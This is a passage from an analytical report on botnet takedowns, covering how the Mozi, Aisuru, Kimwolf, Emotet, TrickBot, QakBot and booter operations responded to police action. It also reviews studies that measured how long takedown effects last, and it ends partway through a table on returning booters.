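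ESET's *Infamous IoT botnet Mozi taken down via a kill switch* (2023) suggests that the sender was either Mozi's creators or Chinese police who had obtained their cooperation. The valid signature and the new program's close resemblance to the original code support both possibilities. Nobody has claimed responsibility. The sender had the operators' signing key, which the defenders in the Sality operation lacked, and could therefore shut down the entire botnet within days without poisoning peer lists.

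The update also closed some of the routes a rival could have used to take over the devices Mozi left, which few takedowns do. It did this by blocking ports and disabling remote logins.

### Competition for devices, and the Rapper Bot case

Seizing a botnet's control servers leaves its devices as insecure as before, and can make them easier to capture. A working bot often kills rival malware on its device, and that protection ends if the bot stops running or the owner restarts the device. Other operators constantly scan the internet, so one of them soon captures the device. Roland Dobbins of the network-security company Netscout told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that other malware generally reinfects a cleaned device within minutes of it going back online.

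The best-known example comes from a *Wall Street Journal* article of 15 September 2025. *The FBI Destroyed an Internet Weapon, but Criminals Picked Up the Pieces* (McMillan, 2025) reported that an American takedown the month before had freed as many as 95,000 devices. Damian Menscher, a Google engineer who co-wrote the Mirai study, told McMillan that a scramble for the devices followed, and that Aisuru's operators took more than a quarter of them and immediately began launching record-breaking attacks.

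Details in McMillan's account identify the botnet that lost the devices as Rapper Bot, although McMillan does not name it. The account refers to a 22-year-old Oregon man whom prosecutors charged in August with running a botnet that had disrupted the social network X. *Oregon man charged with administering "Rapper Bot" DDoS-for-hire Botnet*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, names the accused as Ethan Foltz. Agents searched his home on 6 August and took over administration of the botnet, and the office's industry partners reported no Rapper Bot attacks between then and the announcement on 19 August. Prosecutors estimated that the botnet had roughly 65,000 to 95,000 devices, and McMillan's figure is the top of that range.

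A quarter of those devices would be about 16,000 to 24,000. XLab put Aisuru at around 300,000 devices in late April, based on a leaked picture of its control panel, and again in September, so the captured devices would have made up about 5% to 8% of it. Aisuru's main expansion had come earlier, in April. An anonymous informant whom XLab considers credible said that one of the operators broke into the server that distributed updates for Totolink routers, which added more than 100,000 devices in a short time.

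KrebsOnSecurity reports that Aisuru had already exceeded 11 terabits per second (Tbps) in May. The attack that Cloudflare, a company that shields websites, announced on 1 September measured 11.5 Tbps, and Aisuru reached 29.6 Tbps on 6 October. Prosecutors said Rapper Bot's largest attack might have exceeded 6 Tbps. If a quarter of Rapper Bot's devices supplied a quarter of that, they added about 1.5 Tbps to Aisuru's capacity, which is useful to an attacker but far too little to explain the rise.

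The 8% figure may be too low. The complaint against Foltz describes Aisuru as apparently shrinking while Rapper Bot grew, and shortly before the search Foltz boasted of having the biggest botnet in their community. If XLab's informant overstated Aisuru's size that summer, the captured devices made up more than 8% of it. Both accounts describe the botnets taking devices from each other before the police arrived, and XLab describes them fighting over a particular type of video recorder.

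This is good evidence of displacement. The takedown ended Rapper Bot and let Aisuru, its strongest competitor, take over some of its devices. Dobbins said the remaining botnets divided up the devices, so the total number hijacked may not have fallen by much. But the added devices did not make Aisuru more resilient, and its control channels were as open to seizure as before.

### The March 2026 operation

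In October 2025, Aisuru's operators used the botnet to start Kimwolf, a variant that could reach devices behind a home router, which older botnets mostly could not. Kimwolf reached them through residential proxy networks, services that relay strangers' traffic through ordinary people's internet connections.

Defenders acted against both botnets before the police did. The telecoms company Lumen blocked traffic to more than 550 of their control servers over four months, according to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026). On 2 January 2026 the security firm Synthient published the weakness Kimwolf was exploiting. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that this slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but that several other botnets then copied its method of infecting devices and competed for the same ones. This competition resulted more from the disclosure and Kimwolf's success than from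 any takedown.

On 19 March 2026 American authorities seized domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure used by the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. Police in Canada and Germany took action against suspected operators on the same day. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, said in *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* that the four botnets had hijacked more than three million devices in total.

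| Botnet | Attack commands alleged by prosecutors |
|---|---|
| Aisuru | More than 200,000 |
| JackSkid | More than 90,000 |
| Kimwolf | More than 25,000 |
| Mossad | More than 1,000 |

Kimwolf was much better known than JackSkid, but JackSkid's operators and customers issued over three times as many attack commands. These counts don't measure the size of the attacks, and Kimwolf's main business was relaying traffic.

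Canadian police searched the Ottawa home of Jacob Butler on the day of the seizure and arrested him on 20 May. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that Butler, then 23, faced charges in Canada and the United States for allegedly building and running Kimwolf. Canada later extradited him, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*.

The March seizure cannot have caused Kimwolf's redesign, because the version CyberScoop describes, with the blockchain record and the Tor backup, was already active in February. The article's headline could suggest that the developers rebuilt Kimwolf after the seizure.

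### Who launched the attacks that followed

Very large attacks became more common after the seizure. Cloudflare (2026) stopped 805 attacks of more than 1 Tbps between April and June, compared with 130 between January and March, even though the four botnets had their servers for most of the first quarter. The increase could have come from those botnets returning several times stronger, from other botnets, or from methods that need no large botnet. Cloudflare's totals don't separate these possibilities, and Cloudflare doesn't mention Aisuru or Kimwolf by name in its report.

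Some evidence suggests that Kimwolf itself continued. Researchers were still describing the February version as active months after the seizure, though CyberScoop reports that it is unclear whether the original group made it or newcomers were using a notorious name. This shows that the code survived, but not how many of the old bots the operators kept or how many of the 805 attacks came from them.

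The day before the seizure, researchers at Nokia Deepfield reported a new botnet derived from Mirai that had infected tens of thousands of Android TV devices and was removing competitors' malware from them. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) presents this as part of a cycle in which rivals expand to fill the gap after each disruption. The cycle is plausible, given what happened to Rapper Bot's devices, but this botnet was already growing when its competitors lost their servers, and nobody has published a count of the devices it gained from them.

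Attackers also made more use of reflection, in which they send small requests to publicly reachable servers and forge the victim's address as the return address. The servers then send much larger replies to the victim, which multiplies the traffic that a few machines can produce. One such method, which abuses a directory service on company networks, grew almost sevenfold from the first quarter to the second. Cloudflare concludes that the balance had shifted from botnet floods towards reflection.

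Its own figures only partly support that. DNS floods rose from 25.7% to 40.0% of network-layer attacks, and Cloudflare defines a DNS flood as an attack in which a botnet sends requests straight to the victim's domain name servers. These percentages cover all 23.2 million network-layer attacks in the half-year, most of them small. Only about one in 25,000 exceeded 1 Tbps, so the percentages are a poor guide to how attackers carried out the largest ones.

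Two months after the operation, the United States was still the largest source of attacks and Brazil the second largest, according to a statement by the DDoS-protection company StormWall in CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026). StormWall also saw almost no improvement in Russia, where powerful attacks continued. Cloudflare, which counted web requests across its own network, found that Brazil had overtaken the United States. The two companies protect different customers, so their rankings need not match.

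An unchanged list of countries would be expected whether the old botnets had recovered or rivals had captured their devices, because a camera in São Paulo sends traffic from Brazil whoever controls it. StormWall's figures are therefore good evidence that the operation did not remove the sources of attacks, but they don't show who was using them. Showing that Aisuru had recovered would require counting the attack commands coming from its own servers, as prosecutors did before the seizure.

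Cloudflare recorded its highest monthly volume in April, followed by a decline that it thinks may reflect Operation PowerOFF, a 21-country action against DDoS-for-hire services. KrebsOnSecurity reports that at least one of the services seized in April had worked with Kimwolf. Because the two operations were only weeks apart and targeted overlapping groups of criminals, a change in the totals can't be credited to either one.

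A more recent takedown targeted the devices and the route into them. On 2 November 2026 Google said it and its partners had dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes, which came with malicious software already installed and secretly rented out their owners' internet connections. KrebsOnSecurity cites experts involved who thought this would probably cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other compromised systems. Kimwolf and JackSkid had both grown by abusing residential proxy networks, so closing one could deprive several competing botnets of new devices at once. Whether it does will depend on how many boxes stay in use with their original software.

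## Rebuilding after a takedown: Emotet, TrickBot, QakBot and Operation Endgame

Aisuru grew by capturing devices that a rival had lost. Criminals also pass infected computers to each other on purpose, and this can bring a botnet back after a takedown. In October 2020 Emotet's operators helped refill the TrickBot botnet, and thirteen months later TrickBot's operators restarted Emotet. Researchers studied both botnets before and after the police acted, which makes it possible to check whether they came back with better designs or mainly with help.

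### Loaders and the trade in infected computers

A loader is malware that installs other groups' malware. Its operators infect as many computers as they can, usually by email, then charge other criminals to install malware on those computers or sell them access. Many of the buyers are ransomware gangs.

Only a few of the infected computers are worth much. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that the Gootloader malware has infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Ransomware gangs used it against at least 44 American victims, who lost about $28.8 million, an average of roughly $650,000 each. A loader's operators can therefore lose most of their bots and still have something valuable to sell if they keep access to a few company networks.

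*Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) reports that Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank data and by about 2017 had become mainly a loader, a program that installs other malware. The group behind TrickBot, which had also started with bank fraud, was a regular customer. TrickBot could in turn install Ryuk, the same group's ransomware, so a single email might lead to infections with all three.

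Because of this trade, many computers ran malware from more than one group. In a single month of 2019, researchers at a telecoms company saw more than 17,000 internet addresses contact both Emotet's and TrickBot's servers. If police removed Emotet from one of those computers, TrickBot could download it again without anyone having to trick the owner again.

### Emotet's three layers of servers

Black Lotus Labs worked out how Emotet's servers fitted together by watching traffic between them, and described three layers in *Emotet Illuminated* (2019). The outer layer consisted of some of the infected home computers. Emotet installed a module on them that opened a port on the owner's router, so that other bots could connect from outside and use the computer as a relay. The relays passed traffic to a middle layer of hacked web servers, which other bots also contacted directly. The web servers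 forwarded everything to the innermost layer, where each of Emotet's two separate botnets typically had a single server.

In May 2019 Black Lotus Labs confirmed 310 control addresses in the outer two layers, and 208 of them belonged to infected computers. Each copy of Emotet carried more than 40 of these addresses, and the operators updated the list often, so defenders achieved little by shutting down a few servers. But there were only two innermost servers, and Black Lotus Labs found both by looking for the address that the hacked web servers had in common.

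### The January 2021 takedown

Police took control of Emotet through its own servers. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), published on 27 January, describes an operation by eight countries against several hundred servers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, investigators replaced the malware on some of Emotet's servers with their own file, which the bots then downloaded as a routine update. The file stopped Emotet's operators from reaching the bots or installing anything more on them, but it did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed.

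The police update also contained a removal date, 25 April, when it deleted Emotet from the infected machines, according to CPO Magazine's *Emotet Malware Taken Down By Global Law Enforcement Effort*. Ukrainian police arrested two people who, according to Boyarchuk and colleagues, set up and ran the servers.

Few takedowns have removed as much as this one, which took out the servers, the bots and some of the staff. But other members of the group remained free and still had the source code. Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021) cites Britain's National Crime Agency, which found that the group had moved $10.5 million through one virtual-currency platform in two years and spent almost $500,000 on its infrastructure. Not all of the $10.5 million was profit, but the infrastructure had cost only about 5% of that sum. The group could therefore afford new servers, though it would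 find it harder to replace the infected computers.

### The return through TrickBot

TrickBot solved that problem by installing Emotet on computers it had already infected. On the evening of 14 November 2021, nine and a half months after the takedown, several TrickBot botnets were distributing a file that the malware-research blog cyber.wtf (2021) identified as Emotet. The file had been compiled that same evening. Cisco Talos confirmed that TrickBot's control servers were ordering infected computers to download and run it.

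According to the security firm AdvIntel, as summarised by Binary Defense, ransomware gangs could not buy enough access to company networks, so former members of the Ryuk operation persuaded Emotet's former operators to rebuild the botnet from their existing code. Security Affairs, citing the same research, says the Conti ransomware gang persuaded them. The two versions largely agree, because the group that ran TrickBot had operated both Ryuk and Conti.

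Boyarchuk and colleagues write that BazarLoader and IcedID took Emotet's place for a time. That is displacement, but if AdvIntel is right, other loaders had only partly replaced Emotet, since customers with a fully satisfactory substitute would have had little reason to ask for it back. For most of a year, the takedown had apparently left ransomware gangs short of a service they wanted.

### What was new in the new Emotet

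Intel 471's *How the new Emotet differs from previous versions* (2021) found that the operators based the new loader on code from December 2020 and January 2021, the last weeks before the takedown. In that takedown, police took over the servers and sent the bots a false update. The table compares the main changes in the new version with that method.

| Change | Probable purpose | Would it have stopped the police update? |
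|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve encryption instead of RSA | New, separate keys for secrecy and for checking data | Only if the operators kept the signing key off the servers |
| No modules until a bot reports its running programs | Keeping researchers out | No |
| Seven commands for running files in different ways | Installing more kinds of malware for customers | No |
| No infected computers used as relays | Unclear; perhaps the rebuilding was unfinished | No |
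| More heavily disguised code | Slowing down analysts | No |

The change in encryption looks most like a response to the takedown. The old Emotet used one RSA key both to encrypt traffic and to check that data was genuine, while the new one used a separate key for each. Replacing the old keys would have made any copies the police had taken useless, but new RSA keys would have been enough for that. The separate signing key would have protected the operators against a repeat of the police update only if they stored its private half where the police could not reach it, and outsiders can't tell where they stored it.

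There is better evidence that the operators were reacting to researchers. The old Emotet sent a list of running programs when it first contacted a server. The new one sent the list through a separate module, and the operators withheld everything else until they received it. They later collected details of the computer's hardware too. WeLiveSecurity explains that this helped them tell real victims from researchers' test machines, and that they went to great lengths to avoid being tracked after the comeback drew so much attention. The takedown contributed to that attention, so it was at least an indirect cause of these changes.

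The new Emotet had a simpler server layout than the old one. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) found no infected computers acting as relays in the new botnet's first four months, although such relays had supplied two-thirds of the control addresses in May 2019. It counted roughly 200 control servers over those four months, compared with 310 in May 2019 alone.

Boyarchuk and colleagues nevertheless call the Emotet of 2022 resilient to analysis and takedowns. Their strongest evidence concerns how it avoided detection. Among 19,791 samples, they found 139 different sequences of programs that Emotet used to install itself, although four sequences accounted for about 80% of the samples. The operators changed their methods often enough to make detection difficult for antivirus companies. But the study covered only January to June 2022, when no police operation on the scale of the 2021 one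 tested the servers.

### Emotet's size and decline

Emotet was clearly smaller after its comeback, but the counts from before and after the takedown can't show exactly how much smaller. Police linked about 1.6 million computers to Emotet between April 2020 and mid-January 2021. Black Lotus Labs counted about 130,000 bots between November 2021 and early March 2022. The first number is twelve times the second, but it covers a period more than twice as long, and dividing each by its number of months reduces the ratio to about five. Police also had the operators' own servers, while Black Lotus Labs saw only traffic that crossed its parent company's network.

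To infect a computer, Emotet usually needed somebody to open a Word or Excel file and allow its macros, small programs stored in the document, to run. Its decline began when Microsoft started blocking macros by default in documents from the internet in July 2022. WeLiveSecurity reports a large drop in infections and no significant activity that summer.

The operators returned in the autumn. ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus* describes a large campaign in which Emotet installed IcedID for another group. But Emotet's operators had trouble finding another method that worked as well. In March 2023 they tried macros again, then a script hidden in OneNote files, then emails pretending to come from the American tax office. The campaigns became smaller, and by early April the botnet was inactive.

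In July 2023 WeLiveSecurity judged that Emotet was probably inactive because its operators lacked an effective way to infect computers. It also mentioned unconfirmed rumours that they had sold all or part of the botnet in January. One of the last updates recorded the program's inner workings in a log file, which suggested that its author did not fully understand the code. If there was a sale, losing the original programmers may have contributed to the decline. Either way, Microsoft's change had closed Emotet's main route into new computers, which the 2021 takedown could not do.

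### TrickBot after October 2020

The operation against TrickBot was less thorough, and the group was active again much sooner. On 22 September 2020 somebody, reportedly US Cyber Command, got into TrickBot's servers and changed the settings file sent to bots so that they would try to contact an address that led nowhere. The operators restored the correct file within 24 hours, according to Intel 471's *Trickbot down, but is it out?* (2020). They took longer to repair the damage from a second attack of the same kind.

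CrowdStrike's *WIZARD SPIDER Update* counted almost 10,000 downloads of the false settings, about 1% of the million or more systems TrickBot had infected. Even the bots the operators lost for good may have mattered little to them. Intel 471 notes that the operators picked out their most valuable victims early and installed other tools there, so they still had access to networks they were already attacking.

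Microsoft followed in October with court orders against the servers. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that the company and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 servers they first identified, then 58 of the 59 that the operators tried to add. By 18 October they had disabled 120 of 128 in total. TechTarget's *Microsoft* reports that Intel 471 found a recent TrickBot sample could no longer connect to its servers.

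CrowdStrike, however, wrote in the same month that TrickBot had returned to its usual pace. Its assessment dealt mainly with the September attacks on the settings file, so it does not contradict Microsoft's count of servers. It also covered the whole criminal group. From 14 October, Emotet was installing TrickBot on computers it had already infected, very likely to replace the bots TrickBot had lost. The group was also using BazarLoader more, and CrowdStrike knew of more than a dozen ransomware cases since the operation began.

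The group already had a second loader, BazarLoader, when defenders attacked its first. IBM's *Trickbot rising* says that researchers first identified BazarLoader in April 2020, five months before the first strike, so it was not created in response to the takedown.

New versions of TrickBot appeared on 3 and 18 November. Their changes, described by Arsene and Tudorica (2020), in *TrickBot is Dead. Long Live TrickBot!*, do not all point the same way:

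- The operators added digital signatures to updates in the first version, which would have made false updates harder to send. The signatures were missing from the second version.
- All the ordinary control servers in the second version seemed to be hijacked MikroTik routers.
- A backup address used EmerDNS, a naming system based on a blockchain, which no registrar controls.
- The operators stopped using Tor to deliver TrickBot's add-on modules, although Tor makes servers hard to locate.

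The signatures are the clearest sign that the operators learned, since attackers had just sent the bots false settings, but the operators did not keep using signatures. They had already been using routers. The seven original servers that Microsoft had not yet disabled were all hijacked household or office devices, and routers were particularly hard to clean up because internet providers had to do it without cutting off their owners. This resembles selection within a single botnet, since defenders removed the ordinary servers first and the operators then built on the type that had survived.

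The blockchain address probably came from BazarLoader's programmers. Arsene and Tudorica found that the same key controlled both TrickBot's backup address and some of the Bazar malware's addresses. As with Kimwolf's move to Ethereum, the takedown seems to have encouraged a group to adopt an existing technique.

The rebuilt TrickBot was probably not much harder to disrupt. A later Bitdefender analysis, reported in B2B Cyber Security's *Botnet*, identified 71 TrickBot control servers, 54 of them in the United States, where courts could order hosting companies to shut them down.

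### QakBot after August 2023

QakBot was another old banking trojan that had become a loader. In August 2023 the FBI and its partners took it over and deleted it from victims' computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reported more than 700,000 infected computers and the seizure of about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. Police announced no arrests, while the Emotet operation had led to two.

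QakBot reappeared on 11 December 2023 in a small email campaign aimed at the hotel industry. The new version was a 64-bit program with different encryption, but it still depended on ordinary servers and never regained its former scale. In May 2025 American prosecutors charged a man living in Russia whom they described as the leader of the group behind QakBot. They alleged that after the takedown his group used a method that doesn't need a botnet, in which it flooded employees' inboxes with junk email and then posed as technical support to get into their companies' networks.

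| | Emotet | TrickBot | QakBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown | January 2021 | September–October 2020 | August 2023 |
| First sign of return | Nine and a half months | 24 hours after the first strike | Three and a half months |
| What happened to the bots | Police removed the malware | Most remained infected | Police removed the malware |
| Redesign | New encryption, more checks on victims, simpler servers | Signed updates (later dropped), routers, blockchain backup | 64-bit version with new encryption |
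| Arrests at the time | Two | None | None |

In these three cases, the botnets were gone for longer when the police removed more of them. The two that lost their bots were gone for months, while TrickBot, which kept most of its bots, was working again the next day. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they count against the idea that a harder takedown provokes a faster or stronger return.

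### Operation Endgame and the return of its targets

European and American police began Operation Endgame in May 2024. They acted against several loaders in the same week rather than one at a time, including IcedID, Bumblebee, SmokeLoader and what remained of TrickBot. They seized more than 100 servers and arrested four people. Hitting several loaders together makes sense if the groups behind them can reinfect computers for one another.

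A second large round in May 2025 targeted Bumblebee and TrickBot again, which shows that the first had not stopped them for good. It also targeted QakBot and a new target, DanaBot, a malware service that its operators rented to other criminals. VentureBeat reports that DanaBot had infected more than 300,000 systems and had been running about 150 control servers and gaining about 1,000 victims each day. American prosecutors charged 16 people, but the group worked from Russia, apparently without interference from the authorities there.

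DanaBot returned with a new version in November 2025, about six months after the May round. Latrodectus, another target, also returned before the end of the year. Lumma, a program for stealing passwords, recovered fastest. Microsoft and several governments seized some 2,300 of its domains in a separate operation in May 2025, and it was active again within weeks. Its operators had kept their customers and could register new domains.

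An arrest may have worked better against VenomRAT, a program for controlling other people's computers. Arnold (2026), in *Botnet Spotlight*, notes that Latrodectus returned, but expected the arrest of VenomRAT's alleged developer to bring a lasting decline in the number of servers controlling it. Arnold made this forecast only months after the arrest.

Police seized 235 servers and 257 domains in the latest round, on 12 November 2026, according to *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026).

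| Target | What it does | Servers | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CastleRAT | Gives attackers remote control of computers | 120 | 39 |
| Gootloader | Installs malware through hacked websites | 14 | 218 |
| StealC | Steals passwords and installs other malware | 102 | Not listed |

Police had already struck StealC in June 2026. The Dutch police statement *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) says they have watched for new StealC servers ever since and that the number taken down has now reached 102. That appears to be a running total, so the headline figure of 235 probably includes servers removed over several months. Criminals kept setting up new StealC servers after June, and police took down about five a week.

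Gootloader's design made it hard to disrupt, and the Dutch police say regular changes to its methods had long prevented a takedown. Police cleaned 681 hacked websites and acted against the main suspect, but did not announce an arrest. The operation was less than a month ago, so it is too early to know whether Gootloader will return.

### Better designs or better connections

These groups learned from takedowns, but most of what they learned helped them avoid researchers or serve customers. Emotet came back with old code and fewer layers of servers. TrickBot's operators adopted one good defence against false updates, then abandoned it. The later QakBot was smaller, and its alleged leader turned to methods that didn't need a botnet. None of the groups built anything as hard to take down as GameOver Zeus had been years earlier.

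The operators' main advantage was their connections. IBM's *Despite Conti shutdown, operators remain active and collaborative in new factions* describes the TrickBot group as a loose "group of groups" with close partners behind Emotet, QakBot and IcedID. Such a network can lose any one of its programs and keep its programmers, customers and access to infected computers, so it recovers more by shifting to other programs than by learning from the takedown.

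Critics of repeated strikes can cite the same facts. TrickBot's group switched to BazarLoader, and its ransomware attacks continued. Arnold reports that control servers similarly moved between hosting companies in the second half of 2025. The number of active servers fell by 76% at Huawei and 43% at Amazon, which had apparently become better at removing them, but rose significantly at several other companies. Arnold expected the servers to keep moving instead of disappearing, because demand from criminals had not fallen.

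But moving can crowd control servers into a few badly run networks, which Arnold points out makes it easier for other companies to block those networks and gives police clearer targets. Disabling servers within hours also forces operators to spend most of their time replacing them. Microsoft said it could find a new TrickBot server, identify its host, settle the legal procedure and disable it in under three hours, and it saw signs that TrickBot's operators were concentrating on replacing servers instead of on new attacks. By comparison, Emotet's hacked web servers remained in use for an average of 29 days after its 2021 comeback.

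Microsoft aimed only to keep TrickBot's operators busy until the American election on 3 November 2020. Repeated strikes suit a limited goal like this. For a lasting effect, defenders have to keep finding servers faster than criminals can replace them, and pay people to do it indefinitely. It is not yet clear whether the Dutch police can sustain this effort against StealC.

Repeated takedowns are also less useful if each one leaves a partner botnet running. In January 2021 police removed Emotet from infected machines but left the TrickBot infections that Emotet had installed, and Emotet's operators used those to rebuild. Without TrickBot, they would have had to start by sending spam from new machines and persuading people to open it.

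## What measurements of takedowns show about selection

Researchers have to measure many botnets, or the harm they do, over a long period to learn how often operators react to takedowns and whether botnets as a group became harder to disrupt. The history of one botnet can show only that its own operator reacted. Four research programmes have tried to make these broader measurements. They mostly recorded the amount of spam, attack traffic or malware before and after a takedown, and hardly any of their data describe the designs of the botnets that survived.

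### How long the effect lasts

In *Evidence-based Cybersecurity* (2016), Benjamin Edwards estimated the effect of 12 botnet takedowns on spam. The data covered ten years and more than 127 billion messages from over 440 million addresses at 260 internet providers in 60 countries. Edwards and co-workers estimated the concentration of spam-sending machines at each provider, which they called "wickedness".

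A simple comparison of spam before and after a takedown would be misleading. Wickedness was usually stable from week to week, but it sometimes jumped by several orders of magnitude. If a takedown happened to follow such a jump, spam would have fallen anyway. The researchers therefore built a model that predicted each provider's level from its past levels and from outside factors, such as national income and the levels at neighbouring providers. In outline, it looks like this:

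*w*ₜ = *a* + *b*·*w*ₜ₋₁ + *c*·*x*ₜ + *d*·*s*ₜ

Here *w*ₜ is the wickedness in week *t* and *x*ₜ represents the outside factors. The term *s*ₜ changes from 0 to 1 at the takedown or a set number of weeks later, so *d* measures how far spam then departed from what the model would otherwise have predicted.

Most takedowns reduced spam only for a short time. *Marked for Disruption*, which summarises an earlier version of this work, reports that most effects were minimal after six weeks and that the effects of takedowns involving a seizure lasted longest. The effects also varied greatly between countries, and some takedowns that reduced spam worldwide increased it in some places. Operators replacing lost bots with machines elsewhere could explain these increases, but spam counts don't show which botnets sent the spam.

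*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found the same six-week figure in a related market. It studied police action against booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. Some booters use botnets, but many bounce traffic off badly configured servers. In December 2022 police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating.

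The researchers had four records of attacks over two years. Two came from Hopscotch and AmpPot, networks of decoy servers that log attempts to use them in reflection attacks. The others were alerts from customers of Netscout, a network-security company, and booters' self-reported attack totals. The researchers modelled the weekly counts, allowing for trends and seasons. A coefficient of β means that attacks were multiplied by e^β, and the percentages below are calculated from this.

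| Record of attacks | Change after the December 2022 seizures | 95% confidence interval | Change at Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | −39% | −62% to −3% | −37% |
| AmpPot | −43% | −63% to −13% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | −16% | −26% to −4% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | −13% | −20% to −5% | −9% (not significant) |

UDP is the simple internet protocol that booters mostly exploit. Netscout's count of attacks using the other main protocol, TCP, did not change significantly.

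The last column shows that in two of the four records, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, as they did after the takedown a year later. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on what the police achieved. Attacks returned to their pre-takedown level after about six weeks.

Police seized another 13 domains in May 2023, and none of the records shows a significant effect. This is weak evidence that the seizures failed, because the estimates are imprecise. AmpPot's data are compatible with anything from a 58% fall to a 9% rise.

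Whether a takedown appears to have worked can also depend on which traffic researchers count. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found that after an earlier seizure of 15 booter sites in December 2018, some kinds of request traffic associated with reflection attacks fell to between 23% and 40% of their previous volume. But with a stricter filter, based on attacks the researchers had bought against themselves, it found no significant reduction in attacks using NTP, a protocol for setting computer clocks.

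A recovery within six weeks doesn't require stronger botnets. The same operators may have rented new servers, rivals may have taken their customers, or newcomers may have entered the market.

### Domains that defenders missed

Some recoveries were quick because the takedown was incomplete. To find out how many of the botnets' domains Microsoft had missed, Nadji and colleagues reviewed three of its operations: the first against Kelihos in September 2011, one against a Zeus botnet in March 2012, and one in September 2012 against Nitol, which used names under the domain 3322.org.

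Their system, rza, started with the domains listed in the court papers. It searched a historical record of domain lookups for other names that had pointed to the same servers during the week before the takedown. From these it picked out the names that known malware had contacted and those with a bad reputation score. The researchers then used the number of lookups as a stand-in for the number of victims:

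ratio = median daily lookups of the suspicious domains ÷ median daily lookups of the domains Microsoft dealt with

A ratio above 1 means the suspicious domains received more traffic than the ones in the takedown. The figures for Zeus and Nitol use the domains Microsoft sinkholed, while those for Kelihos use the domains listed in the court papers.

| Operation | Domains contacted by known malware | Domains with a bad reputation |
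|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Zeus | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Nitol | 13.8 | 19.0 |

Microsoft seems to have caught most of the known malware domains in the first two operations and missed most of them in the third. For the Nitol operation, it took control of all of 3322.org and kept answering lookups for every name it did not judge malicious, so some criminals got a more reliable name service than before.

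The ratios in the second column are less certain because a domain can have a bad reputation and share a server with a botnet without being part of it, and nobody had a complete list of the real control domains to check against. A follow-up study in 2015 added two more takedowns and estimates of botnet size.

These findings matter for selection because an overlooked domain can make a botnet seem more resilient than it is. None of the 10,135 malware samples from the Nitol case had a DGA or a P2P backup, so any of those botnets that kept running did so because defenders had missed some of their domains. In the Kelihos case, lookups of the listed domains stopped completely on the day of the takedown. Kelihos malware had a P2P backup, and new versions soon appeared.

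### What three malware operations did next

*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) came closer to observing how operators respond. The study used records of 81.5 million downloads by 12 million users of Symantec's security products, sampled one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016. Each record listed the file, the server it came from and the program that started the download. Police acted against three malware operations in autumn 2015, so the researchers could follow each one for most of a year.

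Defenders sinkholed Dridex, which stole bank logins, for 60 days from 9 October. The number of servers and domains delivering it rose throughout the operation and kept rising until the end of February. These servers were spread over as many as 35 countries. Ife and colleagues suggest that the operators may have been retaliating, which criminologists call defiance. They also point out that the police may have sinkholed the control servers while the malware was spreading from different ones.

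This growth is also hard to read as a reaction to the sinkhole, because only two of the sampled days came before 9 October. By then police had already arrested one operator, in August, and carried out an earlier sinkhole operation in September, so Dridex could have been recovering from those actions. Its activity then declined from March onwards, and the researchers could not tell why.

Dorkbot spread through routes such as USB sticks and chat programs. Police and security companies sinkholed its domains and seized servers around 3 December. Its network activity dropped sharply but briefly. The drop is hard to interpret because Dorkbot's activity had always been erratic, with peaks about every 12 weeks. Its main download server moved from a German site to a server in Poland three weeks before the takedown, and to France three weeks after it. The move to France looks like displacement, but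 given the earlier move, it may not have been a response to the takedown.

Upatre was used only to install other malware, mainly a bank-fraud program called Dyre. Around 18 November, police in Moscow arrested Dyre's operators, and Upatre's network activity fell for the next five weeks. In mid-April, Upatre began to spread from domains that looked computer-generated. The researchers found 139 of them on a single day, all with names that followed the same pattern under .ru, Russia's top-level domain.

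There is only weak evidence that Upatre's switch from email services to generated domain names was an adaptation to earlier takedowns, as Ife and colleagues think it could have been. The switch came five months after the arrests, and generated domain names do not protect anyone from arrest. The domains were also clustered on a small set of internet addresses, so the new system was more centralised than the old one. At about the same time, many more kinds of malware began installing Upatre. All this would fit a new distribution business, perhaps run by different people. The researchers tracked each malware family as a whole, so they could not tell whether its operators had changed.

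The three cases only loosely fit the finding that seizures work better than sinkholes. Activity fell after both seizures and not during the Dridex sinkhole, but Dorkbot showed no lasting effect.

### Booters that quit and booters that came back

The best measurement of selection concerns operators rather than designs. After police seized booters in December 2022 and again in May 2023, Vu and colleagues recorded which ones returned and how quickly.

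| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time until return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to relaunch | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Seized domains registered through US companies | 88% | 69% |

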